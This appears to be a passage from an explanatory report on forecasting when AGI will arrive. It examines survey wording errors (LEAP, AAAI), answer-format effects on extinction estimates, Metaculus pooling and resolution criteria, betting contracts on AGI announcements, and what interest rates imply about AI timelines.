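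In the first LEAP survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report described as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

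In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the chance that he will win the election, which could be 70% or 90%. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, so the actual percentage will be close to 0% or 100%, even if an eruption is about as likely as not.

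The institute's reading is right in one special case. If the whole panel is sure to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody chooses it otherwise, the share that a panelist should expect on average equals the probability of rapid progress. If the panel could be split or mistaken, the two come apart. A forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example with two outcomes, rapid and not rapid. Suppose that a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Then:

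expected share = 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% means the panelist gives it only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows what the panelists assumed about one another, so the published figure can't be converted back into a probability.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by the square of the error, which rewards giving the average of the possible shares, here 36%. A rule based on the size of the error would reward giving the median, here 20%, because the panelist thinks that outcome is much more likely. Few people filling in a long survey would work this out. The scenarios and the question took up three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading the question. Many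 of the others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report was roughly right by accident.

The institute asked this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking experts about their peers separates the group's judgment from any one person's stubbornness. But titotal replied that a single question can't do that. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

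By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. To fix the problem, titotal proposed asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, then asking a second question about the panel, which the institute can score.

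There is some evidence that people misjudge what their own group thinks. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked for the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The public's median answer was 30%, but when members of the public guessed what that median would be, their median guess was 40%. When the question instead fixed the probability and asked for a year, both groups predicted their own group's date accurately, but each expected the other group to give an earlier date than it did.

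Bouchard's first complaint about the LEAP question, which remains unresolved, was that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard thought this might lead panelists to treat the slow scenario as the least they should expect. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, but accepted that the report should have described the scenarios as best matches rather than exact forecasts. The institute would have to give another group a different set of scenarios to find out whether the original ones skewed the answers.

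### Percentages and long odds

The most extreme wording effect the institute has found concerns human extinction rather than AGI. A survey of college graduates, which accompanied the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 in two ways. One version asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. The other version showed people the odds of some unlikely events, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". According to Bouchard, the median answer to that version was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

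The odds version also included examples, one of which, according to Grace, was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Someone who has just read that may start from a very small number and adjust it, whereas a blank box for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99. Readers who discussed the result under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) disagreed about whether the examples or the odds format mattered more. One suggested a follow-up that would show one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

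The number format alone could plausibly explain some of the difference in answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people read numbers, reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than the equivalent "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" might therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage, but something far smaller than 1 in 100 when asked for a "1 in X" figure. Percentages are also awkward below 1%, where they need decimals.

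It is not known whether AI researchers would change their answers as much. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter, because a thousandfold drop would turn 2% into 1 in 50,000.

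Grace, whose surveys put the median researcher's estimate of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more, gives several reasons for doubt. As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. A person who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. And respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher, which would be odd if exposure to other small risks usually lowered estimates. These arguments make it unlikely that researchers' 5% means one in several million, but only an experiment on researchers could show whether the figure would stay the same if the question's format changed.

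The answer format probably distorts AGI timelines most at the early end. A forecaster who thinks AGI is almost impossible within two years might write 1% in a survey that asks for percentages and 1 in 10,000 in one that asks for a "1 in X" chance. The format has less effect on the year by which forecasters give AGI an even chance, since "50%" and "1 in 2" are both familiar.

### Comparing two surveys

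*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a good example of a careful comparison. The organisers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, using a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. The paper notes that the audience had chosen to come, the populations were different, the new question added the word "unimpeded", people picked a band instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed, so it doesn't conclude that opinion had shifted.

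The same care applied to timelines gives a few practical rules.

1. Compare the full definitions and whatever respondents read just before the question. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey changed many questions besides the definition of HLMI.
2. Check the answer format. If a survey used both formats, check that it gave them the same weight as the survey you are comparing it with.
3. Convert conditional dates into unconditional ones, and "years from now" into calendar years. A researcher who says "20 years" in every survey has a date that recedes by a year each year.
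4. Combine both sets of answers by the same method. When Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 data through their own method, the date came out as 2058 instead of 2061.
5. Look at who answered, and give most weight to changes among the same people.

The evidence that AI researchers brought their dates forward between 2022 and 2023 is strong, because AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in the same mix of formats both years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents given fixed probabilities. Even the 2023 respondents who got the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Wording can explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates,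 but not why both moved earlier.

The evidence for 2016 to 2022 is much less clear. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The HLMI dates alone would suggest that opinion was steady, and the FAOL dates alone would suggest that doubt was growing.

It is even harder to tell how experts' dates have moved since 2023. Comparing ESPAI's 2047 with LEAP's 2050, or with the 2057 that LEAP's figures imply, doesn't measure a change in opinion, because the definition, the question, the method and the people all differed. LEAP's repeated questions provide better evidence. In spring 2026, LEAP asked again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their impact. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters'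 from 7.50 to 7.89. These are real changes of mind about how much AI will matter, but not about when AGI will arrive.

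## What do forecasting platforms and betting markets say?

In late October 2026, the pooled forecast on Metaculus gave an even chance that the first "general AI" would arrive by November 8, 2030. That is about 17 years before the date from AI Impacts' latest published survey and 20 years before LEAP's, although all three definitions differ. Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet real money, list contracts that pay out when a company announces that it has built AGI, whether or not it has. Platforms and markets run continuously, so they pick up changes of opinion between surveys.

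### How Metaculus pools forecasts

Each Metaculus user who answers a question about a date draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest curve, numbers the curves from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives curve number n a weight that grows with n:

weight ∝ e^(√n)

Metaculus then averages the curves and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%, much as AI Impacts does. But it gives recent forecasts far more weight, while AI Impacts weights everyone equally. About 1,900 people have answered the Metaculus question about general AI, and under its formula the 60 newest forecasts carry about half the total weight.

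The weighting helps the date respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few dozen active users largely determine the date. If a different few dozen are active next month, the date can move without anyone changing their mind.

Metaculus awards points for accuracy only after a question closes, and its two main AGI questions stay open until about 2200 unless a qualifying system arrives first. A forecaster who correctly predicts a very long wait will therefore die before receiving any points for it.

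### What would count as general AI

Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about "general AI". Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one in January 2020. As Metaculus (2023) words it, a "single unified software system" must meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.
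- It scores at least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test, which checks whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

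Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market on the same question, repeats:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it with difficult questions.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
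- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, at the first attempt.

In both questions, "unified" means that one system does all the tasks and can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question. A developer can't qualify by combining four specialist programs.

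Today's models do well on the conditions that resemble exams. They solve mathematics far harder than the SAT's, average over 90% on MMLU and write programs well beyond interview level. Some of the detailed requirements are still hard to meet or verify. It is hard to show that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and scoring 75% in every MMLU subject is harder than it sounds because the official answers in some subjects contain so many errors.

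The Turing tests are a bigger obstacle. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* cites an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. But those text chats lasted five minutes, and fooling hostile judges for two hours is much harder. A model may also give itself away by answering too well, since few people can answer graduate-level questions on every subject within seconds. It would have to hide its abilities to pass, and customers don't pay for models to do that.

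The harder question also remains open because of the model car, which requires general robotic skill. For the easier question, *Montezuma's Revenge* has long been an obstacle. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against, citing the game and the rule about a unified system. But OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for its GPT-6 Astra model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. A model that can do that could probably learn a 1984 video game, but somebody has to run the test and publish the result, so the Metaculus dates are partly forecasts of when that will happen.

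### How the Metaculus date has moved

80,000 Hours reports that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. An undated copy of the Metaculus question is consistent with the December figure and includes the quartiles. The table also uses later Metaculus copies, a figure that a Manifold user noted on December 24, 2025, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved on March 15, 2026.

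| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2024 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 |
| About February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| About August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| December 24, 2025 | | May 2033 | |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 | |
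| Late October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Some secondary accounts put the median in early 2026 at 2031, others at 2033. The dated readings support 2033 at the start of the year, then a fall to late 2032 by mid-March.

Over about eight months in 2025, the median date moved more than three years later. It then moved earlier by almost as much, so in October 2026 it was close to the February 2025 date. The expected wait, however, had shrunk from five years to four.

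Between October 2025 and October 2026, forecasters mostly cut the probability of a long delay. The date by which they gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving moved almost nine years earlier, while the 25% date moved less than seven months. This halved the interquartile range, from nearly 17 years to about eight and a half. The 25% date had less room to move because it was only three years away at the start.

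The date for weakly general AI moved only slightly over the same year, from October 17, 2027 to September 3, 2027. By late October 2026, its lower quartile, September 23, 2026, had already passed. This can happen because the question resolves to the date when developers first publicly describe the system, which could be months before anyone agrees that it qualifies. Some forecasters may therefore think that a qualifying system already exists.

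Metaculus's forecasts are slightly inconsistent. Users expect a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. Superintelligence shouldn't come before general intelligence. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for general AI, but the most likely reason for the odd order is that the general AI date includes time for the model car and the two-hour Turing test.

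People also disagree about whether the harder conditions are hard enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the qualifying system AGI. The market had only seven traders, so this figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

### What the betting contracts pay out for

The price of a contract works as a rough probability because traders can profit by correcting it. Someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents by paying 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until traders no longer expect to profit from either.

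Kalshi's broadest AGI contract covers any company. Solflare, a crypto wallet whose users can trade the contract, gives the rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?* A company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and describing a system as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" does not count. The rules don't define AGI or require any test of the system.

Kalshi's simpler contract on OpenAI pays out if the company announces that it has attained AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Polymarket's contract for 2025 also depended on an announcement, which could come from OpenAI or "an official representative", according to Struct. The price of "Yes" ended near zero.

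| Contract | Deadline | Price in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI | before 2029 | 64% |
| | before 2030 | 71% |
| | before 2031 | 73% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | before 2028 | 29% |
| | before 2030 | 46% |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI | before 2027 | 12% |

The Kalshi prices for OpenAI come from Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* and the Polymarket price from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. These prices had changed little in the preceding months. In April, Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 was 44%. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement in 2026.

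Traders gave a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029, when Metaculus's median for general AI was still in or near the 2030s. Both forecasts can be right, because a company can announce AGI long before its system could build a model Ferrari, which Metaculus's question requires.

Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question does depend on capability. In April 2026 its expected year was 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median in March. But an expected year is an average, so very late dates pull it later than a median. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders, so the gap is probably weak evidence of a difference in opinion between the two sites.

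None of these contracts or Metaculus questions depends on how developers build the AI. If OpenAI announced AGI tomorrow, every holder of a "Yes" contract would be paid, whether the system was a larger transformer or something completely new. A contract on whether scaling is enough would need a written rule for telling broad scaling from a new paradigm, and a judge to apply it.

### An announcement that might not count

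OpenAI came close to testing the wording in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists at the September 3 launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Tech Trenches quotes the remark as "For me personally, I do think we're there." Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

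A trader holding "Yes" could argue that a company's president is an official representative when speaking at its official briefing, while one holding "No" could answer that "for me personally" makes the remark a private opinion. Brockman's remark apparently did not settle the bet, since four days later the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

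Jensen Huang's claim that month is less ambiguous. Kalshi's rule requires a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself, but Huang, the head of Nvidia, was talking about OpenAI's model (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

Money can also change what a company announces. Under OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it officially reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches, an April 2026 amendment removed that condition, which left OpenAI with one less financial reason to formally declare AGI. People who forecast announcements therefore have to follow contract negotiations and marketing as well as technology.

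### Why a long-dated price can mislead

Even if a contract's wording were perfect, its price could differ from the probability. Money in a four-year bet can't earn interest elsewhere. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in four years is worth:

0.50 × $1 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.43

A trader who is sure the probability is 50% should pay no more than 43 cents, so anyone who reads that price as a probability will understate the trader's estimate by seven points.

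By the same calculation, a "No" contract is also worth 43 cents to the trader. But one "Yes" and one "No" together always pay $1, so their prices have to add up to about $1. She should therefore buy "Yes" only when it costs less than 43 cents, and "No" only when "Yes" costs more than 57 cents. Between those prices, she earns more by keeping her money in the bank, so she has no reason to correct the price.

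In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on whether any company would announce AGI before 2030 traded at 71%, with three and a half years left. A trader who could earn 4% interest elsewhere would have had no reason to buy either side if she put the chance between about 67% and 81%. The upper figure is slightly too high because the contract pays as soon as a company makes the announcement. Exchanges can narrow this range by paying interest on money in open bets, as Kalshi has done.

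Betting ties up money that could earn interest, which can keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance within four years would pay at most 81 cents for a "No" contract that pays $1, so she has no reason to bet against the event until "Yes" costs more than 19 cents. "Yes" could therefore stay at 15 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 5%.

Few people trade these contracts, which makes them even harder to interpret. By June 2026, traders had exchanged about $810,000 on Kalshi's OpenAI contracts and $78,000 on Polymarket's. By comparison, The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports $6 million on a single Polymarket contract about when Anthropic would go public. These totals count the same dollar each time it changes hands, so the amount at risk may be much smaller. With so little trading,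 one confident person can move the price several points, and others would earn little by moving it back.

If Kalshi's prices are probabilities, the chance that a company will announce AGI is about a third in each year until the end of 2028. The yearly chance falls to 7% by 2030, assuming no company has announced it by then. The drop is probably due to thin trading in the distant contracts, though traders may really think that companies will either announce AGI soon or stop talking about it.

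Kalshi bars anyone with important non-public information from betting on the contract, which excludes some of the best-informed people. The Information reports that companies have been rushing to stop employees from using company secrets on prediction markets. The ban keeps insiders' knowledge out of the price if it works, but if it fails, other traders risk betting against the people who will write the announcement.

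### Who decides what happened

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how a contract's terms can differ from its title. A contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power as Iran's Supreme Leader also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator. Exchanges settle thousands of contracts a month, so some are bound to depend on such details. AGI contracts are especially prone to this problem because people disagree about what "AGI" means.

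Polymarket leaves settlement to a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, anyone who disagrees can challenge it, and holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on cases that remain in dispute. Voters may have bets on the result. ClearMarket notes that the AGI contract relies on several sources and has no rule for breaking a tie. If OpenAI said that Brockman was speaking only for himself while most newspapers reported that OpenAI had announced AGI, the rules wouldn't determine which to follow.

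On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually settles it. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several related markets deleted their account, so nobody could explain what they had meant by AGI. Traders then debated which other market's definition to borrow. One trader proposed using their own market's definition, which avoided "technicalities with Turing tests".

### What winnings are worth after AGI

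A bet that AGI will arrive pays out only if it does, and a dollar may then be worth more or less than it is now. The winnings would be worthless if AI had killed everyone, and would matter less than they would today if it had made everyone rich.

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it arrived. Leaving interest aside, buying "Yes" at price y makes sense for her only if:

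0.50 × 0.5 × (1 − y) > 0.50 × y

That holds when y is below one-third. She thinks AGI is as likely as not, yet she won't pay more than 33 cents.

The effect should be small for the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, because a company can announce AGI while the world is still much the same. It would matter more for a contract that required AI to have transformed the economy.

Money could also become more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human labor and each household's share of the AI depends on its wealth at the time, so households compete to become rich beforehand. In such an economy, a bet that paid out when AGI arrived would be worth more than its probability alone would justify.

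### What interest rates suggest about AGI

Thin trading is not a problem in the market for government bonds, and some economists think that bond prices reveal when investors expect powerful AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either very fast growth or extinction would raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die have less reason still. Lenders would have to offer savers a higher rate, and borrowers would have to pay it. A standard approximation is:

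real rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer money now to money in a year, all else equal. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ = 1, each extra percentage point of growth adds about a percentage point to the real interest rate. Halperin gives the same rule of thumb in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

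If investors discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, and expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth jumped to 10%, the rate would be 11%. A 30-year bond covers the years before and after the jump, so its rate depends on when investors expect the jump. If they were certain that growth would jump in 15 years, the 30-year rate would be about 7%. If they gave that jump a 50% chance, and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout, the rate would be about 4.4%.

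When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Roytburg reports that real rates rose by three to four percentage points from 2021 to September 2026. Since they were around or below zero in 2021, they are now probably near 3%, far below the roughly 10% that Halperin would expect if investors believed the AI companies' talk of rapid growth. Some of the rise may reflect AI, but central banks also raised rates to fight inflation, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

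Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices because many other things affect share prices. On the first trading day after Huang said that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 15%. AGI might not make AI companies very profitable if they compete as fiercely as Uber and Lyft. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits, so Nvidia's shares could fall even if AGI were real.

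Company spending is no clearer a signal. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That could mean they expect AGI soon, but the same review points out that a company might spend the money because it fears falling behind a rival or has few other attractive investments.

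Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the interest-rate argument on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, so they will save less. But AI might create things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. People who expected that would want to save for it, which would hold rates down.

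It is also unclear how much fear of extinction would raise interest rates. Someone who thinks humanity has a 30% chance of dying out still needs savings in case it survives, and few people seem to run down their pensions because of AI. The effect of fast growth on rates doesn't depend on this fear, so the objection weakens only part of the argument.

Competition for wealth would make low interest rates even harder to reconcile with short AI timelines. In a model where households compete to build wealth before AI arrives, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

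Still, interest rates are evidence about growth, and AGI could arrive without explosive growth. The 35 Metaculus users who forecast the world economy five years after AGI gave a median growth rate of 7.4% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. By Halperin's rule, an investor who was certain of that forecast and of AGI in 2030 should expect a 30-year real rate of 6% or 7%, about twice the current rate. Bond investors as a group evidently don't believe both, or haven't acted on those beliefs.

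## What do experts say when asked directly whether scaling is enough?

Most experts doubt that scaling is enough. In AAAI's survey, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is good evidence that most respondents thought something was missing, but much weaker evidence about how much is missing, and no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

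### The AAAI survey

AAAI is a scientific society whose members work on logic, planning and robotics as well as neural networks. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field. They worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 themes, including AGI. AAAI also surveyed its wider community and got 475 replies. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students. 53% of the replies came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

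These people are closer to the technology than the economists and policy staff on the LEAP panel, but most of them don't work at the companies that train the largest models. It isn't clear whether that makes them better or worse judges. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake in a technology, which favours a professor over an employee with shares. They also cite a prediction from sociology that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. A professor who has never trained a frontier model may be one step removed. Professors also have their own interests, since scaling could make some of their research obsolete.

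### How many people the 76% covers

Live Science applied the 76% to all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Most of the percentages in the report's chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160 (58.75%, for example, is 94 out of 160), so about 160 people, or 34%, probably answered the questions on that theme.

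The total of 475 therefore doesn't show how many people answered the question about scaling. The table shows what the 76% would mean if the AGI theme had been as popular as each of the other themes.

| Share of the 475 who answered | People who answered | People who doubted scaling | Doubters as a share of all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as for embodied AI | 147 | 112 | 24% |
| 34%, as for ethics and safety | 160 | 122 | 26% |
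| 55%, as for reasoning | 261 | 199 | 42% |
| 100% | 475 | 361 | 76% |

Most of the 475 probably doubt scaling, even in the lowest case, where only 147 people answered the question. For that to be true, at least about 38% of those who skipped it would have to share the doubt. But the 76% figure describes only the people who chose the theme, and AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

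People who choose to answer questions about AGI might be enthusiasts, or they might be tired of hearing about it. In the same survey, 77% of respondents would put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% would do the reverse. Enthusiasts evidently didn't dominate, though some respondents' dislike of the race to AGI may have influenced their view of whether it would succeed.

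### What the respondents were doubting

AAAI asked about "current AI approaches", and journalists interpreted the phrase differently. Live Science took it to mean large language models. So did The Decoder's headline, although the article referred to existing AI systems in general. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described the question as being about adding more computing power and data, which is scaling in the narrow sense. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way".

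These are different claims, and a researcher could accept one and reject the others. For example, she might think that more compute and data won't be enough, but that language models will reach AGI with better reinforcement learning and a way to keep learning after release. She would then agree with TechSpot's version and disagree with Live Science's. Because companies are already working on both improvements, she might also think the field is on the right path.

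*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current paradigm as large transformers pre-trained on human-generated data, fine-tuned in several stages and released with frozen weights. It counts a change as an "evolution" of that paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models, and it expects AGI to require some of these evolutions. It reserves "paradigm shift" for larger changes, such as analog computing, chips that imitate the spiking of neurons, or pre-training by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. Someone who held this view could tell AAAI that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and still expect to reach it without a paradigm shift.

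*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes believers in scaling as expecting the current paradigm to reach AGI at sufficient scale, "with incremental architectural improvements along the way". It describes a much wider range of views among doubters. Some expect targeted innovations to be enough, such as adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks, or AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for a design that learns to predict abstract features of a scene instead of every detail. Others think today's architectures may not even be able to invent the ones that could reach AGI, which would rule out scaling as an indirect route too. The mildest doubters and the mildest believers may expect much the same research to succeed and disagree only about whether to call it scaling.

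AAAI's question also had no deadline. Some respondents may have meant that scaling would never produce AGI, and others that it would eventually, but only with more chips and electricity than anyone could supply in their lifetime. Ines, the invented forecaster who doubts scaling but gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2036, would have answered "unlikely" and been among the 76%.

Nor does the result mean that scaling has a 76% chance of failing. That would repeat the mistake in LEAP's first report, which presented a share of votes as a probability. Suppose the 76% give scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gives it 60%. The average across the whole group is then:

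0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 60% ≈ 30%

The same split of answers would give an average of about 15% if the doubters gave scaling a 1% chance, and about 45% if they gave it 40%. That difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to build another data center.

The survey was also done when reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, two months before AAAI published the report, and no respondent had more than about half a year's experience with such systems. Later progress might have changed some minds, but it isn't clear in which direction. Respondents who had doubted that models could reason might now be more hopeful about current approaches, while those who took "scaling" in the narrow sense could reply that the gains came from a new kind of training, which they had said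 the field would need.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AI has already reached that level. Current approaches have already succeeded by their standard, though not yet by the standard of a robot that can do any job.

### Would neural networks need help from symbolic AI?

A larger majority of the survey's respondents, 84%, thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% held this view but did not call it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would work. That would make sense if they took "current approaches" to include systems that combine neural networks with other software.

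The other software people usually propose is symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. Engineers use symbolic solvers to verify computer chip designs, for example, because a solver, unlike a language model, can guarantee that its conclusion follows from its premises.

AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. The answers were:

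| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50%, but below 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

Nobody's answer fell between 25% and 50%, so the survey probably offered a few fixed options. If so, about 37% picked exactly half, which people also tend to do when they aren't sure what a question means. This question is hard to interpret because the answer depends on how you measure a system. If a language model spends an hour writing a proof and a symbolic program checks it in a second, the system might be half symbolic by number of components but almost entirely neural by computing time.

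The respondents had chosen the reasoning theme, and 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Some of them presumably build symbolic systems. But only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% required a guarantee that the result was correct. So the 61.8% seems to reflect a judgement about what will work, and not just a belief that reasoning is symbolic by definition.

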